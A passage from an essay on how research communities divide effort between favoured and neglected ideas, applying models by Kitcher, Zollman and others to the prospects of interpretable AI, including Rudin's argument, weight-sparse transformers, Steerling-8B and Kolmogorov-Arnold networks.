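A field can put too many people on its favourite idea even when chips and software play no part in the choice. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a community should divide its members between two theories when one looks more likely to be right.

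Suppose there are ten researchers. Theory 1 has a 70 per cent chance of being true and theory 2 has a 30 per cent chance. If *n* people work on the true theory, they solve the problem with a chance of *n*/(*n* + 2), so one person has a chance of a third and ten people have a chance of 83 per cent. (This formula and the numbers are invented, but they follow Kitcher's reasoning.)

| On theory 1 | On theory 2 | Chance that someone solves the problem |
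|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 58% |
| 8 | 2 | 71% |
| 6 | 4 | 72.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 71% |
| 0 | 10 | 25% |

If all ten people consider only which theory is more likely to be true, they will all choose theory 1. The community then does much worse than it could, because the tenth person on theory 1 adds very little but would add a lot as the first person on the other theory.

Kitcher argued, surprisingly, that ambition can help. Suppose the researchers want a prize, and everyone working on the successful theory is equally likely to win it. If eight people work on theory 1 and two on theory 2, each person on theory 1 has a 7 per cent chance of the prize. Each person on theory 2 has a 7.5 per cent chance, because they have fewer rivals on the same theory. Nobody gains by switching, so the community settles at this split, which gives almost the best possible result. Michael Strevens (2003), in *The Role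 of the Priority Rule in Science*, made a related case for the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. A second discovery of the same thing adds little to knowledge and earns little reward under this custom, so people have a reason to avoid crowded projects.

Klinger and colleagues, who also measured the variety of AI topics, review several economists' models that reach gloomier conclusions. In one by Daron Acemoglu, researchers have strong reasons to improve the dominant technology even when society would gain from keeping an alternative alive, because whoever does so receives little of the alternative's eventual value. In another, by Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus, companies race to do the research that pays soonest and neglect research that would lead to larger discoveries later.

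The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how one person's choice affects the next person's. In Kitcher's model, researchers share a prize, so each newcomer makes a theory less attractive to the next person, and the group spreads out. In Arthur's model, each newcomer makes a technology more attractive, and the group settles on one. Both effects occur in AI research, where a popular method is crowded but also comes with free software, suitable chips, jobs and reviewers who understand it. These advantages seem to have outweighed the crowding in recent years, judging by how many researchers now work on language models.

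### When fast communication ends exploration

In Kitcher's model, researchers know each method's chance of success in advance. Kevin Zollman (2010), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, modeled groups that must learn by experiment which of two methods is better. In each round, a group uses the method it currently thinks is better, sees how well it does and shares the result with the groups it is connected to. Zollman found that communities in which every group sees every result agree faster than less connected ones, but more often settle on the worse method.

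To see how this can happen, suppose that the old method is known to succeed half the time. The new one succeeds 55 per cent of the time, which nobody knows. Ten groups each try it ten times and drop it if fewer than half of the trials succeed. A group that looks only at its own results has a 26 per cent chance of dropping the better method. If the groups pool their 100 trials, that chance falls to about 13 per cent, but now all ten drop it together, and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the error. If they work separately, the chance that all ten give up is about one in 700,000. (The price of this safety is that two or three groups will usually be using the worse method.)

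Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. Some doctors in the first half of the twentieth century suspected that bacteria caused them, but a large 1954 study found no bacteria in more than a thousand samples, and most people dropped the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize.

The early history of neural networks partly fits this pattern. The American groups knew about one another's failures and left the field within a few years of one another, while Amari, Fukushima and Ivakhnenko carried on at a distance and made progress. But the distance meant that hardly anyone in America took up what they found. Zollman also showed that stubbornness can have the same effect as poor communication, because stubborn people keep experimenting after others have given up, but a community with both may never agree.

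Later work has narrowed the claim. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, 2017) found that limited communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that the two methods are nearly equal, there are few groups, or each experiment is small. A field with thousands of researchers and quick experiments would usually do better to share everything. Some problems in modern AI fit that description, but others require training very large models, which is slow and expensive.

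### A rule for small bets

All these models favour some spending on less popular ideas, but a funder also needs to decide how much a particular idea deserves. The simplest rule is to pay if

chance of success × value of success > cost.

The value should include only what the money adds. If another group would have developed the same method two years later, the benefit is two extra years of use.

Suppose a research programme costs $10 million and has a 1 in 200 chance of producing a method worth $1 billion more than existing ones. The expected value is 0.005 × $1 billion = $5 million, which is less than the cost, so the funder should refuse.

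The funder could instead pay 1 million dollars for a trial and spend the other 9 million only if the trial goes well. Suppose all good methods and 10 per cent of bad ones pass the trial. About 10.4 per cent of projects then reach the second stage, and the average cost is 1 + 0.104 × 9 = 1.9 million dollars. The same idea is now worth funding, and would be for any chance of success above about 0.2 per cent.

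However, the trial has to be fair. As the comparison of LSTMs and transformers showed, some gains hardly appear in small models. If the trial would miss three-quarters of the good methods, the expected value falls to 1.25 million dollars and the bet is no longer worth making. The rule is also easy to abuse, because anyone can justify almost any project by claiming a large enough prize. And since budgets are limited, funders may still have to pass over a good bet for better ones.

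### Doubts about costly lock-in

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think that harmful lock-in is rare. An early choice can have lasting effects without doing harm, as when a country picks a side of the road to drive on. It can also turn out badly for reasons nobody could have foreseen. They consider it a market failure only if somebody could have known of a better option at the time and there was a practical way to reach it whose benefits exceeded its costs.

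Liebowitz and Margolis apply this test to an example in Arthur's 1989 article that does not involve chance. The first user of technology A gets 10 points and the first user of B gets 4, but B improves faster and is better once more than 30 people have adopted it. Arthur's users all choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that if the users knew these figures and expected many others to join them, they could all choose B from the start. If only a few people knew, they could buy the rights to B, pay the first users to adopt it and recover the money from later ones. Landowners do something similar when they offer cheap leases to the first businesses in a new district.

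Liebowitz and Margolis's main historical case is the video recorder. Sony began selling its Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. VHS arrived in 1977, could record for longer on one cassette, and outsold Betamax within months. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. Sony's early lead did not protect it from a product customers preferred. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical account, still lists VHS and the standard typewriter keyboard as inferior technologies that won. Liebowitz and Margolis reject both examples, and their evidence on video recorders is detailed and persuasive.

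The objection is weaker for basic research because it depends on someone owning the better technology. Sony's rivals could afford to promote VHS because they expected to profit from it. Nobody owned backpropagation or the idea of a hidden layer, so nobody could pay researchers to use them in 1975 and collect the profits in 2012. Arthur's model assumes that technologies are open to all, so it describes university research better than it describes the electronics industry.

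In 1970 nobody knew that neural networks would work, so by the standard of Liebowitz and Margolis, abandoning them was unlucky but not a mistake. One could answer that a modest amount of funding would have been enough to find out. They call such arguments hypothetical, since nobody can say what we would know now if past researchers had studied something else. That is generally true, but neural networks are a partial exception because people eventually developed them. Karpathy could therefore rebuild the 1989 network, and others can estimate what it would have cost to train at an earlier date. Nobody can make this kind of check for steam cars or for any other approach that was never revived.

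The revival of neural networks is evidence against permanent lock-in. Symbolic AI had the money, the textbooks, the programming languages and the specialized computers, and still lost its lead. Arthur's model allows for this, because a rival can share the market if the returns to a technology level off. Something like this happened to expert systems, which became harder to maintain as they grew. The graphics chip, which made large neural networks practical, came from an industry that had no stake in the dispute between symbolic AI and neural networks.

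The revival of neural networks does not show that neglected approaches usually recover, because an approach that never recovered would be missing from the history. Even if every good approach eventually returned, it would be worth spending some money to avoid a twenty-year delay.

### From diversity to a particular approach

Kitcher's reasoning also implies that the case for variety is stronger in a larger field. Suppose theory 2 has only a 1 per cent chance of being true, and the other numbers stay as before. A field of ten people should then put nobody on it, because each of them is more useful on theory 1. In a field of 1,000, so many people are already working on theory 1 that the best division puts about 90 on theory 2. This raises the field's overall chance of success by only about one percentage point, but moving those people barely reduces the chance of success on theory 1. AI research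 has grown from a few laboratories in the 1960s to many thousands of people today, so it can pursue unlikely approaches that would have been wasteful then.

None of this favours interpretable AI over other unpopular approaches. The approaches in these models are called A and B, or theory 1 and theory 2, and either could stand for decision trees, capsule networks or artificial life without changing the calculations. Each approach's chance of success is an input to the model. A real field also has hundreds of long shots competing for those 90 people, so supporters of interpretable AI need evidence that their approach has better odds than the rest.

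## Tests of today's interpretable models against opaque ones

The most direct evidence on the prospects of interpretable models comes from comparing them with opaque ones on the same task. The results depend heavily on the type of data. Interpretable models often match opaque ones on tables, where each column has a clear meaning. Language models designed to be interpretable have so far been either very expensive to train or only partly interpretable.

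### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case that people need not give up accuracy to get a readable model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, published in a journal in 2019), Rudin called the supposed trade-off a myth. But her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a patient's age or a person's number of past arrests. On such data, she wrote, neural networks and other complex models often do no better than a short list of rules. She accepted that deep learning had brought major gains on images.

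Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. She reports that three if-then rules about age and criminal record predict new arrests just as accurately. The length of the form also makes errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one error.

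Rudin's explanation is that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well. Whether someone is arrested again depends on many things that courts don't record, so even the best model makes many mistakes, and a huge number of other models do nearly as well. Researchers call these nearly equal models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A large set often contains a model simple enough for a person to read.

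Suppose one in every 1,000 accurate models is readable. If 10 models come close to the best, the chance that at least one is readable is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 per cent. If 5,000 do, the chance is about 99 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the models as independent, which they aren't. The argument is weaker for tasks like recognising photographs, where few models do well. A readable model might also exist without anyone being able to find it.

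Rudin also thinks the usual tests underrate readable models because they use a fixed set of data. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using cable records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the records, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. But because the team could see how its readable models reached their predictions, it could find and correct errors in the records, which improved the predictions significantly.

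Rudin blames the neglect of interpretable models on money and education. A company can charge for each COMPAS prediction but could hardly charge for three rules that fit on a card, and universities now teach deep learning more than interpretable methods. She also points to a graph in a DARPA funding announcement, drawn without units or data, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain.

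She writes that she has never met a high-stakes problem that required an opaque model, but her experience comes mostly from criminal justice, healthcare, energy and finance, where the data suit her methods.

### Comparisons on tables of data

Statisticians had noticed the strength of simple models long before Rudin's article. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by David Hand, who found that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. The last 10 per cent can still matter. If guessing is right half the time and an opaque model is right 95 per cent of the time, a simple model with 90 per cent of the opaque model's improvement over guessing is right 90.5 per cent of the time and makes almost twice as many mistakes as the opaque one.

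Rudin and several colleagues repeated her claim in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), writing that most algorithms predict about equally well on tabular data. Sven Kruschel and colleagues tested this in 2025 by comparing recent additive models with common opaque methods. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), a larger recent test, compared sixteen interpretable methods with one another on 216 real datasets. The explainable boosting machine (a modern additive model) and symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula that fits the data) usually did best at predicting quantities, such as prices. For sorting cases into categories, the ranking of methods was much harder to predict from a dataset's features. Methods designed to keep their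 models very small also took significantly longer to train. These results help someone choose among readable methods, but they don't measure how far those methods are behind opaque ones.

Additive models cannot represent interactions between inputs, as exclusive-or again illustrates. An additive model with two inputs computes *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*), with one curve for each input. For exclusive-or, *f*(1) + *g*(0) and *f*(0) + *g*(1) must both be high, while *f*(0) + *g*(0) and *f*(1) + *g*(1) must both be low. But the two high scores and the two low scores have the same sum, *f*(0) + *f*(1) + *g*(0) + *g*(1), so no choice of curves can work. Similarly, an additive model cannot represent a drug that helps young patients and harms old ones, because it gives the drug the same effect at every age.

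The remedy is to add terms for pairs of inputs, each of which a reader can view as a coloured grid. With 30 inputs there are 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible groups of three, so a model that included them all would no longer be readable, and someone has to choose the few that matter. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using large neural networks, which are themselves opaque, to choose the terms for the readable model.

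*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many inputs. It adds that boosted decision trees, which are also opaque, generally beat neural networks on tabular data. A boosted model adds up the outputs of many small trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It is opaque because a person can read any one tree but can't take in hundreds at once.

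Neural networks have since improved on tables as well. TabPFN, which a group in Freiburg published in January 2025, is a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables. It can make predictions for a new table without further training, and its developers reported that it beat carefully tuned boosted trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows. Rudin wrote her article before such networks existed, so her observation that algorithms differ little on tables needs checking against them.

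Interpretable models for tables are therefore in a different position from neural networks before their revival. They already work about as well as most of their rivals, and people use them. Their supporters can argue for them on present results without having to predict a breakthrough.

### Transformers with almost all their weights set to zero

Language is a much harder test, because text has no columns with fixed meanings. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a language model readable by removing nearly all of its connections. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about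 one weight in 1,000 was left.

They then gave each model twenty simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For every task, another program removed as many units as it could while keeping the error below a fixed level. Removing a unit meant freezing its output at its average value. Gao and colleagues call what remained a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit, the model failed at the task, which showed that it relied on the circuit.

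One circuit deals with quotation marks. A Python programmer can put text in single or double quotation marks, but has to close it with the same kind that opened it. The model does this with 12 components and 9 connections:

1. One unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark.
2. Another unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. Later in the text, the model looks back to the place where the first unit was active and copies the second unit's value from there.
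4. The sign of that value determines which closing mark the model writes.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects open brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far. Two open brackets among 10 pieces of text give an average of 0.2, but among 100 pieces they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that long lists would cause mistakes, and when they tried some, the full model did start to close them wrongly. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary transformers of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is strong evidence that the researchers understood the mechanism.

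These examples are still very small. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and examined them by hand, spending about a day on each. They warn that circuits for complicated behaviour would be extremely large, and that some abilities of better models may have no simple description. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights and found that researchers can identify a meaning for a substantial fraction of the remaining weights, far more than in ordinary transformers.

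### What sparse transformers cost

A weight-sparse transformer needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary one of the same ability, both to train and to run. Part of the difference comes from the chips. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on other work. Scattered weights don't fit into blocks, so a sparse model can't use most of the chip's speed.

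This looks like a case of the hardware lottery, but Gao and colleagues don't think better chips would fully solve the problem. A chip for sparse networks would need wiring to carry each weight to an arbitrary place, and the wiring would take up space that an ordinary AI chip uses for arithmetic. The researchers think the training methods and software could be improved considerably, but they conclude that such models are unlikely ever to match frontier models.

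They hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. A weight-sparse version would take 100 to 1,000 times as many, or between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶, which is within the range of outside estimates for leading models from GPT-4 onwards. A large company could afford that, but the resulting model would be several years out of date.

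When the researchers made a sparse model wider but kept the number of remaining weights the same, it predicted code better and its circuits shrank. However, they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of remaining weights. Training on more text also improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

### Language models with named concepts

The company Guide Labs makes only the last stage of its model readable, which takes far less computing power. Its Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, has about 8 billion weights. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) calls the model the first that can trace any text it writes to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data.

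Steerling-8B builds on the concept bottleneck, a 2020 design in which a model first identifies named concepts in an input and then bases its answer on them. A program for identifying birds, for example, might first estimate wing colour and beak shape. Guide Labs needed a far longer list of concepts for language. It used a program to label more than a trillion pieces of text with over 33,000 concepts, from broad subjects such as politics to narrow ones such as ranked-choice ballot counting.

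An ordinary transformer turns the text into a long list of numbers, *h*, and computes a score for every possible next word from *h*. Steerling-8B first splits *h* into three parts:

*h* = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

The unnamed concepts are ones the model found for itself during training, and there are three times as many of them as named ones. The remainder is whatever the concepts leave out. Since the score for a word is a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, it splits into the same three parts. Here is an invented example for the word "shares":

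| Source | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Named concept: investing | 1.4 |
| Named concept: risk | 0.6 |
| Unnamed concepts | 1.5 |
| Remainder | 0.5 |
| Total | 4.0 |

A user who wants less talk of investing can reduce that concept's contribution directly.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* claims that the design forces every prediction through concepts that people can interpret. The company's technical report of June 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, is more qualified. The researchers tried a version without the remainder, which would have forced everything through the concepts, but it performed so much worse that they kept the remainder. By definition, the three parts then add up to exactly the original *h*, so the transformer can still send any information it likes to the output. (During training, the program sometimes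 drops the remainder at random, which discourages the model from relying on it.)

According to the same report, concepts account for 87.6 per cent of the scores on average. This figure includes the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the model's output a person could follow. In the invented example, concepts account for 3.5 of the 4 points, or 87.5 per cent, but named ones account for only half.

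Even a named concept can mislead, as when a concept labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. Researchers call this leakage and can measure it. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) presents a classifier that leaks much less than earlier ones and is about as accurate as an opaque model in most tests. The classifier sorts inputs into categories, which is a much simpler task than writing text.

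### Who measured Steerling-8B

Most of the published results come from Guide Labs itself. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* puts Steerling-8B within about 10 per cent of the average of six open models of similar size, each of which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives the averages for all seven tests, and then without the two maths tests. (The second set of averages is calculated from the scores in the report.)

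| Model | Year | All seven tests | Without maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 2026 | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2023 | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 2024 | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 60.0 | 71.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2024 | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2025 | 61.8 | 66.1 |

Steerling-8B beats two of the older models overall, but it comes last without the maths tests. Guide Labs emphasised maths in the last stage of training. The result is still respectable for a model that used less compute than any of the others. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the concepts, though, because the models learned from different data and the other models' scores come from their own developers, who may have tested them under different conditions.

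Guide Labs ran a better-controlled test on smaller models. It trained transformers with and without the concept layer on the same data and found that those with the layer performed slightly worse, by a margin that did not grow with scale. Training the models with the layer took between 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Steerling-8B took about 250 times as many as the largest of these runs, and it has no opaque counterpart of the same size. Some of the apparent improvement with size comes from the layer becoming a smaller share of the network. In a network of 10 million weights, the layer would make up 89 per cent of the total, compared with about 4 per cent in Steerling-8B.

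The company also tested whether users can control the model through its concepts. A language model rated how strongly the text expressed the chosen concept and how well it was written, each from 0 to 2. Changing the concept directly gave a combined score of 1.02, and more training raised it to 1.15. Asking for the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 before the extra training.

People outside Guide Labs have begun to examine Steerling-8B. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested it alongside an ordinary language model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The paper's main conclusion is that interpretability methods cannot correct a model's errors even when its internal representations are nearly perfect. This conclusion calls for some caution, because the paper describes Steerling-8B's concepts as medical, while Guide Labs drew them from general web text, code, mathematics and academic writing. A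 post titled *Steerling-8B* on the forum LessWrong objects that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable even if the labelled concepts do not cause its decisions.

Anyone can download and run Steerling-8B, so outsiders can check how it behaves. They can't easily repeat the scaling tests, because Guide Labs did not include the training code in the release.

### Rivals or relatives of neural networks

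Both designs are neural networks. Gao and colleagues use an ordinary type of transformer, train it by gradient descent and add a rule for which weights to keep. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) breaks Steerling-8B down into a sequence of operations. The first half is a standard transformer, and the steps that handle concepts come afterwards. Guide Labs acknowledges that its model is only partly transparent. A user can see that the concept "risk" raised the score for a word, but not how the model used billions of opaque weights to classify the text as being about risk.

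Readable transformers are themselves neural networks, which weakens the comparison with the 1970s. Symbolic AI and neural networks then had separate methods, textbooks and machines, so neglecting one meant losing most of what it could offer. Researchers who build readable transformers can use the chips, software and training methods developed for opaque ones, and can benefit from most later improvements, so they may need less separate support. Their success would show that neural networks can become more readable, but it would not vindicate a rival approach that the field had overlooked.

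### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, or KANs, are an example of a readable alternative that got plenty of attention. A team that included the physicist Max Tegmark proposed them in 2024. According to Bau, the team meant them to replace the standard layers of a neural network and claimed they were easier to interpret and scaled well.

An ordinary unit applies one fixed curve to its weighted sum. In a KAN, each connection has a curve of its own, which training shapes, and the unit only adds up the results. Each unit is therefore a small additive model, and stacking them in layers removes the weakness of a single one. To multiply *x* by *y*, for instance, one unit in the first layer can compute *x* + *y*, and another can compute *x*² + *y*². The next layer squares the first result, subtracts the second and halves the answer:

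((*x* + *y*)² − (*x*² + *y*²)) ÷ 2 = *xy*.

Every curve in this network is a straight line or a parabola, so a person could work out the formula by looking at them. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks are named after Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, who proved in the 1950s that any continuous function of several inputs can be built from addition and continuous functions of a single input.

Each connection in a KAN is a curve that takes several numbers to describe, while a connection in an ordinary network takes one. A KAN with the same number of units is therefore a larger model, which gives it an advantage in comparisons. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, corrected for this by matching either the number of weights or the amount of computation. KANs then did better only at representing mathematical formulas, while ordinary networks did better on general machine-learning tasks and on images,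 text and sound. When Yu and colleagues gave the ordinary networks trainable curves too, those networks equalled or beat KANs even on formulas.

Later results are mixed:

- *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) found the best ordinary network slightly but consistently more accurate. The best KAN was much smaller and trained faster.
- *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) found KANs more accurate on 9 of 12 tables. If the two methods were equally good, KANs would still win at least nine about 7 per cent of the time.
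- *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) used both to find the lowest-energy state of a physical field. The KAN's result was better by 0.0009 than that of an ordinary network with default settings. Against a well-tuned ordinary network, the difference fell below 0.0001, and which method was ahead depended on whether one counted training rounds or seconds.

The physics result suggests that some of the enthusiasm for KANs came from comparing them with poorly tuned alternatives. In the same paper, KANs were more efficient at sizes between about 400 and 10,000 weights, and they are recommended as the safer default for that task. KANs look useful for small scientific problems where the goal is to find a formula. After two years of wide interest, there is still no good evidence that they could replace the layers of a large language model.

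KANs are a counterexample to the idea that unpopularity is what holds readable models back. Many people tried them within months, and fair tests supported only weaker versions of the early claims. Neural networks also disappointed people who tried them in the 1990s, then improved with more data and compute. To make a similar case for KANs, supporters would need to show that their advantage grows with model size, but so far it seems clearest in small models.

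### Five signs of promise

Earlier sections suggest five signs that could have encouraged a funder of neural networks between 1989 and 2006. The table applies them to two groups of interpretable models.

| Sign | Neural networks, 1989–2006 | Interpretable models for tables, 2026 | Readable language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commercial success | Yes, the cheque readers | Yes, in routine use | No clear case yet |
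| Gains from more data | Yes | Some, but they compare best on small tables | Mixed |
| Gains from more compute | Yes, but hard to see in small networks | Few | Yes, in their developers' tests |
| An obstacle that cheaper hardware would remove | Yes, slow training | No, most already run on ordinary computers | Partly |
| A committed research group | Yes | Yes | Yes, but recent |

Interpretable models for tabular data have been used commercially, as neural networks had been before their revival, but they show little sign of hidden potential. Their main difficulty is that there may be too many important combinations of inputs for a person to read, and faster computers don't change how much a person can take in.

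Readable language models look more like early neural networks because they improve with size, and the price of computing limits weight-sparse transformers. Cheaper chips would let researchers build larger weight-sparse transformers, but would also make ordinary transformers cheaper, so the gap between the two could stay as wide as before. Faster computers let neural networks overtake the methods that had been beating them because slow computers had held neural networks back more.

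The signs don't guarantee success either, since expert systems and genetic algorithms showed several of them and did not take over AI.

Opaque language models are improving much faster than support vector machines did when neural networks competed with them in the 2000s. In Guide Labs' table, Llama 2 from 2023 averages 48.2 and OLMo 2 from late 2024 averages 67.3, although both have about 7 billion weights. Steerling-8B, released in 2026, would have compared well with the open models of 2023.

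How far this puts a readable model behind the largest models depends on how fast their compute grows. If that compute quadruples every year, a weight-sparse transformer that needs 100 times as much compute as an ordinary one would be about 3.3 years behind, and one that needs 1,000 times as much would be 5 years behind, even if its builders spent as much as the leading companies. These estimates assume that the ratio stays the same at larger sizes, which nobody has tested. If the builders had a hundredth of the leading companies' budget, the delay would grow by another 3.3 years.
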